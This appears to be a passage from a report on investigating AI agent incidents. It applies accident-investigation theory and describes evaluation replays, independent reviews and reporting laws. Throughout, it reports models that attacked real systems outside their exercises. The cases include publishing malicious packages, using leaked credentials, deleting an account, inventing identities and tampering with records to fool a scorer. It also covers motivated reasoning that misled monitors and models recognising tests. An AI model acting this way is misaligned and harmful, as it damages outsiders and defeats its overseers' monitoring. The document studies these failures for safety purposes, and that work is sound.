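The objection is right about where an inquiry should end, but it is a poor reason not to examine the model. Kroll and colleagues themselves note that a large model combines a vast array of inputs and human decisions in what looks like one part. If a model tends to ignore limits, that tendency came from its training and is, in Reason's terms, a latent condition. Blaming an accident on a model's character therefore leads the inquiry to the company that trained it, whereas blaming a worker's character used to end the inquiry because no manager had made the worker.

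### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found four incidents in which its own models had broken into real systems during security exercises. All the exercises came from the same outside partner. The agents' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, examines what happened:

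| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details in the exercise led to the real internet | Published malicious code on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked credentials that the agent used to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Broke into neighbouring systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
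| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent could not find the answer on the intended target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, took user data and deleted an account |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Tried to give up eight times, and broke into an outside machine |

In July, Anthropic had described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. This explanation appeals to local rationality. It is a reasonable starting point, because anyone told that a network is sealed has grounds to believe that a convincing website is simulated.

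Later experiments support part of it. When Anthropic restarted the research model from the point where its target disappeared, and added an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it gave up within four turns every time. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged access. In replays it used the company's system 69 per cent of the time. Proof that the business was long established barely changed this, but a notice forbidding access cut the figure to 23 per cent, and most of that remaining use was reading data. Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a mistaken belief about its permissions. It was also careless, since it had not checked them, and when researchers asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that it had none.

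Local rationality fits Mythos 5 much less well. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups seemed "like the REAL internet". One step later, it wrote that attacking the real PyPI would not be acceptable, then decided that this was probably a simulation.

To find out whether the evidence was ambiguous, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the agent had received, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the agent had clearly read the evidence that way in 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison has a weakness familiar from hindsight bias, because a question directed the fresh copies to what mattered, and they had not been told, as the agent had, that there was no internet.

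In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, researchers added evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from 11 per cent to about 88 per cent, but the agent carried on outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays with or without that evidence. If changing a belief does not change the behaviour, the belief is a poor explanation for it. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based only on the models' own statements.

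### AISI's replays

In October AISI published similar experiments on the worst episode in its own cyber test, in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary to stay within the amount of text the model can handle. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent submitted the code, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was live. The agent then continued for up to 50 turns, while another AI model invented the responses so that nothing reached a real person. The researchers did this 25 times at each of nine levels of correction.

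After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 corrections. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The results with that section show that a direct prohibition worked far better than facts about the victim. Anthropic, however, had found that one unmistakable line saying a host was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from uploading its package by the original route. Timing probably explains why AISI's corrections had so little effect. Anthropic added its line before the agent had committed to a plan, whereas AISI's agent was about to carry one out. In a further experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The agent stopped 90 per cent of the time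 when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, but only 40 per cent when three turns had passed. AISI's replays are therefore a better measure of how persistently an agent continues an attack than of how readily it starts one.

Anthropic published its own review of the AISI test, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the agent's use of invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty". By contrast, it had found no attempt to hide evidence in the four September cases. "Dishonesty" can here describe the behaviour, which was making false statements to get code accepted, and an investigator can record that without deciding whether a model deserves blame.

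### The setting and the model

In Anthropic's exercises, the instructions were wrong about internet access, and one agent tried to give up but could not. Correcting such conditions in the setting changed what the research model and Opus 4.7 did. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 still attacked after the researchers corrected the false information, which points to something in the model.

Swapping the model tests this directly. Chapanis compared similar pilots in different cockpits and found that the cockpit mattered. Researchers can now put different models in the same cockpit. Both organisations built simulated security challenges that tempted agents to attack outsiders, and these four models took part in both:

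| Model | AISI: runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Anthropic: runs with at least one severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst in both tests, which suggests that the model matters as well as the setting. But the rate for Opus 5 is 1 per cent in one test and 31 per cent in the other. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and used a testing program to actively try to provoke them. Each rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting rather than a fixed trait of the model.

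Kroll and colleagues still have the better argument about prevention, because cutting the exercises off from the internet works whatever the model is like. Anthropic itself believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if this had been done as intended.

### What replays can settle

When a nurse takes the wrong vial from a drawer, investigators see one outcome and have to guess how likely it was, which is partly why hindsight misleads them. They can't repeat the event a hundred times with a different cap on the vial. With an AI agent, they can rerun the task many times, changing details like this, and estimate how likely the error was.

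When Anthropic replayed the research model's decision to stop, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If each further block of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would have had about an 82 per cent chance of stopping within 300 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one block also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, an investigator who had read only the original record would have given the model too much credit for stopping.

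Replays have a weakness of their own, because a model may notice that it is in one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of AISI's simulated challenges that the results it received were fabricated, and AISI left it out of the main analysis of the incident replays. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. AISI cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising the test. Safety inspectors have a similar problem with staff who follow the rules only while someone is watching, but inspectors can visit unannounced.

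### Stated reasons

An agent's written reasoning seems very useful to an investigator. It is somewhat like a cockpit voice recording that also captures thoughts. The agent writes it before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight cannot distort it.

However, the reasoning may justify a decision rather than cause it. AISI listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers' projects also contain. Every clearly invalid argument AISI found supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue, whereas ordinary mistakes should sometimes support the opposite one. Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that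 training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, though it admits that its evidence about the training is indirect.

The audience also seems to affect what an AI agent reports. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers to Anthropic's ordinary follow-up questions, but in 27 per cent when the question included a promise that operators would not read the answer. People also adjust their accounts to their audience, and accident investigators have long treated interviews with some caution.

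Misleading reasoning can defeat automatic monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident when it had access to the agent's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it had access only to the actions. An investigator could guard against the same problem by reconstructing events from the actions alone before reading the reasoning.

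### Copies and retraining

Checks between copies of a model are less independent than they look because the copies share the same dispositions, whereas a hospital's nurses differ, so one may catch what another misses. All four runs of Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional one. The runs also had the same instructions and the same open connection, so this does not isolate the effect of copying, but it does show that repetition gives little protection.

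Copying also changes which remedies make sense. Retraining one worker is usually a weak remedy, but retraining a model affects every copy that runs the new version, which makes it more like redesigning the B-17's switches. It can also make every copy worse at once, as happened when an OpenAI update made its model flatter users.

Retraining needs a diagnosis, though, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It did find that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model excused bad behaviour by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of design faults. That looks like a blunt-end cause, since it lies in how the tasks were designed. But the rate of milder biased reasoning did not rise during training, so the tasks may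 not have caused the habit. Adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

### Punishment and trust

One reason for a just culture is that staff who fear punishment stop reporting mistakes. Training can have a similar effect on an AI agent. Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat can teach it to hide the cheating. The model may then keep misbehaving while its reasoning shows no sign of it. This is a practical reason not to penalise an agent's reasoning, even for someone who thinks fairness to a machine is meaningless.

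Trust is harder to build in a model than in a colleague, whom a manager can get to know over years, because a new version of the model can behave differently from the one that earned the trust. A good record in one kind of work also may not carry over to another. Mythos 5 could say, when asked, that an attack was wrong and then carry it out, so sound answers about ethics do not show that a model will act on them thirty hours into a difficult task. Sanctions for recklessness still have a place, but they have to fall on the people and companies that train, test and deploy the model.

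### Teams of agents

Theories about organisations may also apply to teams of AI agents. People in groups are prone to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents might do the same if each assumes that another has checked the work.

Adding agents could reduce safety if each one then checks for hazards less often. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a hazard 80 per cent of the time, while each member of a team of five checks only 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agent checks is 67 per cent. If they are copies that tend to make the same choice, that chance could fall towards 20 per cent.

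Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. A manager might try the same two remedies with people, and neither requires retraining the model. An investigator who examined each agent separately could easily miss the problem, because an agent that ignores a hazard in a team might check for it when working alone.

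## How the investigator's model and independence shape the findings

Investigators almost always know how a case ended before they start, and this alone changes what they conclude. Their conclusions also depend on their method, which guides where they look, and on the terms of their access to the evidence.

### Judging with the outcome in view

In an early experiment on hindsight bias, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn how the war ended. Four other groups each read a different ending, presented as true. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

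| Ending | Average estimate, ending unknown | Average estimate by those told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace treaty | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace treaty | 12% | 27% |

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it, and they still gave it too high a probability. Raising an estimate after learning what happened could be reasonable, since likely things happen more often, but these people had been asked to set that knowledge aside. Telling reviewers to ignore the outcome is therefore not enough.

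Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the quality of someone's work, an effect called outcome bias. Robert Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. They wrote a second version of each case, keeping the care identical but changing temporary harm to permanent or the reverse. Each reviewer saw only one version. The share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points when the harm was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

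OpenAI appealed to this problem in its report on the Hugging Face intrusion, where it wrote that some early signals could have led to an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight" (quoted in Forlini). This may be fair, and an investigator could test it by giving security staff at other companies the 27 June alert, mixed with harmless alerts from the same month, and asking which runs they would stop. The OpenAI responders' decision to let the ExploitGym run continue was ordinary if most of these staff would do the same, but hindsight is a poor excuse for it if most would stop the run.

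### What manuals tell investigators to look for

Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals. All eight were based on a model in which accidents come from a chain of failures and weakened defences, much like Reason's Swiss cheese model. The researchers summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". Investigators whose manual has a heading for training but none for deadlines will produce findings about training, and the organisation will then usually fix what they found.

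They compared documents, so they did not measure how much a different manual would have changed a particular investigation. In a 2010 study they interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that choosing a better accident model may not help much. Many investigations stopped at causes that already had a practical remedy, much as Heinrich had advised in 1931. This saves time, but it leaves causes that are expensive to fix, such as understaffing, out of the report.

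### Different methods, same accident

A few researchers have applied several methods to the same accident. Paul Salmon, Miranda Cornelissen and Margaret Trotter (2012) used AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP to analyse the 2008 disaster in New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned on an outdoor course.

AcciMap allowed the researchers to connect decisions by government and the outdoor centre to events in the gorge, but it has no fixed list of causes, which makes it hard to combine the results of many accidents. HFACS has such a list, but its categories come from aviation and mostly cover causes within the organisation. STAMP led them to look for missing controls and feedback. They found all three methods useful and recommended combining a systems method with a list of causes written for the industry in question.

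Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson (2014) did a similar comparison, analysing the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England with three methods: AcciMap, STAMP and a method used by Australian transport investigators that is based on the Swiss cheese model. They concluded that all three could be used to analyse the accident as a system, which counts against the claim that the Swiss cheese model is obsolete. The Australian method and AcciMap gave more concise diagrams, while STAMP followed systems theory more closely.

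Both studies relied on existing inquiries. A researcher who applies STAMP to an official report can rearrange its facts or notice gaps, but cannot ask witnesses new questions. The comparisons therefore probably understate how much the choice of method matters at the start of an investigation.

Analysts using the same method often disagree as well. The developers of HFACS have reported good agreement between analysts, but Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) found low agreement when staff at an Australian military air traffic control unit used a local version. The staff disagreed even about the broad categories, and those who classified the same incidents again months later often chose different categories the second time.

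Raw agreement can also overstate how consistently analysts classify findings, because some agreement occurs by chance. Suppose two analysts sort findings into "individual" and "organisational", and each puts 70 per cent under "individual". They would agree 58 per cent of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 70 per cent, that is only 29 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance ((0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58)).

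Systems methods also take more time and training. Underwood and Waterson (2013) interviewed 42 safety experts in ten countries about why so few practitioners use these methods, and time and training were among the obstacles that came up. Good figures for the extra hours are scarce, so a manager choosing between methods cannot easily weigh the time each one would take.

None of these studies shows that organisational or resilience methods are followed by fewer accidents than simpler methods. Comparing accident rates before and after a change of method would not show whether the change helped, because organisations often change methods after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably be better anyway. The argument for the broader methods is that they uncover causes an organisation can act on. That is a good reason to use them after a serious accident, but a weak reason to do a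 full STAMP analysis of every minor fault.

### How aviation separates safety from blame

Under Annex 13, the international standard for investigating aircraft accidents, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any judicial proceedings should be separate. The annex also restricts the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements, though a national authority can allow it if the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations.

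The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, has been fully independent of the American transport department since 1975. It can subpoena evidence and chooses its own questions. It still needs help from the companies involved, because they know their equipment best. Manufacturers and airlines can therefore join an investigation to help establish the facts, but they take no part in the board's analysis or its decision on probable cause. Lawyers and insurers cannot represent them during the investigation.

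Aviation also protects people who report near misses, for reasons that go back to December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA, much as Babcock & Wilcox's warning failed to reach Three Mile Island.

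The FAA responded by setting up a reporting scheme, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the names. The FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involves a crime or an accident. These written rules establish a just culture, and the scheme works partly because the people who read the reports cannot punish the pilots.

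### The outside review at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and a third from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In late July METR had published a proposal for how such investigations should work, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. What the reviewers got was well short of it:

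| | NTSB investigation | METR's proposal | Review at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The board | Independent researchers lead the work, or at least review it in depth | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed seven questions |
| Staff | The board can compel testimony | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The equipment or model | Investigators can examine the wreckage | Access to every model involved | No access to the main model |
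| Records | Subpoena | Full transcripts and searches of training data | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 agent messages and files |
| Time | Usually a year or more | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
| Control of the report | The board publishes it | Not specified in The Decoder's account | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

OpenAI planned for only two days on site but invited the reviewers back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from searches for signs of the intrusion, and the last visit added 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. Wijk and colleagues say they significantly expanded and revised their findings as a result. But even the larger set contained few, if any, transcripts from the tens of thousands of agents that never found the board, so the reviewers could not compare the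 attackers' runs with ordinary ones.

The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the messages agents had exchanged in training since May and the damage they did inside OpenAI after 13 July. The agreed questions concerned the models, their instructions and reasoning, what they did, how they worked together, whether they hid anything, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how staff investigated.

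As a result, the review covers agents in detail and managers hardly at all. It illustrates what Lundberg and his co-authors found in the manuals, except that here the company under investigation had helped write the questions.

METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the reviewers used the credits to analyse the evidence. The transcripts were often millions of words long, so the reviewers needed AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the attackers' point of view uncritically. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description. Human investigators who apply the principle of local rationality can make the same mistake if they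 reconstruct someone's reasons so sympathetically that they stop checking them.

The reviewers' dependence on OpenAI's goodwill is more serious. They admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to them. Readers can't check how those judgement calls changed the text. The reviewers' openness about this is a good reason to trust them, but the influence they describe is also a good reason not to rely on this arrangement after a worse accident.

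Critics called the team too small and the scope too narrow, and some refused to call the review independent. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent" (reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*). In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the reviewers' access to any information. The letter also cited an OpenAI employee who had told Time that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. The review had to leave out some questions, including whether the intrusion was part of a broader pattern.

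Hugging Face and OpenAI each published their own report. According to Forlini, Hugging Face's report includes lines of code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's covers events before, during and after the attack, almost entirely in prose and without the exact instructions it gave the agents. The three reports do not contradict one another much, but someone who read only one would form a different idea of what needs fixing depending on which one it was.

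METR's own proposal has a bias too, because it uses "root cause" mainly to mean the training that produced the behaviour. The Decoder lists techniques such as removing parts of the training data to see what changes. These would show why the agents attacked, but not why the responders advised on 27 June that the run could continue. METR also wants interviews with staff, so that question would be easy to add.

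### Better terms, and a single reviewer

METR has since worked under different terms at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a review in October, although it made no redactions. For the next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. This is an improvement because readers can at least learn that something has been cut.

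Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. These evaluators assess risk rather than investigate accidents, but a team already inside the company could start work on the day of an accident.

METR's large share of this work is less reassuring. It has also run pilot projects with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical support to the European AI Office. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given in September, METR's president stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed. If METR's methods have a blind spot, companies and governments may all share it, like layers of defence with a common weakness. Anthropic is also working with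 the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which should help if they use different methods.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has endorsed the aviation model. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he named the FAA and the NTSB as examples worth copying. Three weeks earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published a review whose dates OpenAI had set. Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body with the NTSB's powers to demand documents and testimony. They would limit it to serious incidents and protect confidential information. They argue that no American agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise.

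### What the law requires after an incident

The law has moved faster on reporting than on investigation. The EU's AI Act and two American state laws require developers of the most capable models to tell the authorities about certain incidents:

| | Which incidents | Deadline | What the developer must report about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | Without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The act requires "relevant information" and possible corrective measures. The code asks for a root cause analysis |
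| California | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Nothing specific |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California | 72 hours | Nothing specific |

California's SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could comply without looking for a cause. This is reasonable for a first alert, since nobody knows the causes of a complicated accident within 15 days, but the law does not require a fuller report later.

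The European code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The report's root cause analysis covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A company could also explain there why its staff had ignored warnings, but the list doesn't include workload, deadlines or who had the authority to stop a test. The evidence from the manuals suggests that most companies will report only what is on the list.

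Many near misses fall outside these laws. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and, in May and August, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them. California's law is unlikely to cover this, since nobody was hurt, but it is the kind of event that pilots report to NASA. Anthropic told the government voluntarily.

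Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after AI breakouts. This is largely true of incidents without injuries, though slightly overstated given the laws already in force. It is unclear whether even the Hugging Face intrusion must be reported under California law. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, but mostly to fool an automatic scorer, and the law counts deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

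According to Hoefer, the White House's new task force on AI said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Whether the process will protect those who report may matter as much as how quickly they must do so, because state attorneys general have already demanded records from OpenAI.

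### Which remedies organisations choose

The largest study of what happens after AI incidents relies on news coverage. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, started with 9,705 entries from three public databases, each represented by one article, and used an AI model to classify the responses in 6,893 of them. They used an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories for the many reported responses that did not fit it: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

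The added categories account for 9,629 of the 23,994 responses, or about 40 per cent. About four in five entries include at least one of them, but this adds little to the first figure, because with an average of 3.5 responses per entry, a 40 per cent share would produce roughly that result by chance.

The categories cover very different responses, from restricting a faulty product, which can stop the harm, to denial, which protects a company's reputation and leaves the hazard in place. Popchanovska and colleagues use Leveson's theory to explain how denial can prolong harm by delaying the feedback that regulators and courts need to act. They did not check whether companies carried out the measures they announced, or whether any of those measures worked.

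News reports are also a poor source of information about organisational remedies, because they are more likely to cover a lawsuit than the addition of a second person to the night shift. Read and colleagues observe that systems thinking has yet to reach the media or the justice system, so a database built from articles will probably show more punishment and less redesign than occurred.

Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 internal root cause analyses conducted over eight years at one American medical centre. Training was the most common of the 731 proposed remedies, at 20 per cent, followed by process changes and reminders of existing policy. The same types of accident kept happening during those years, even after repeated investigations.
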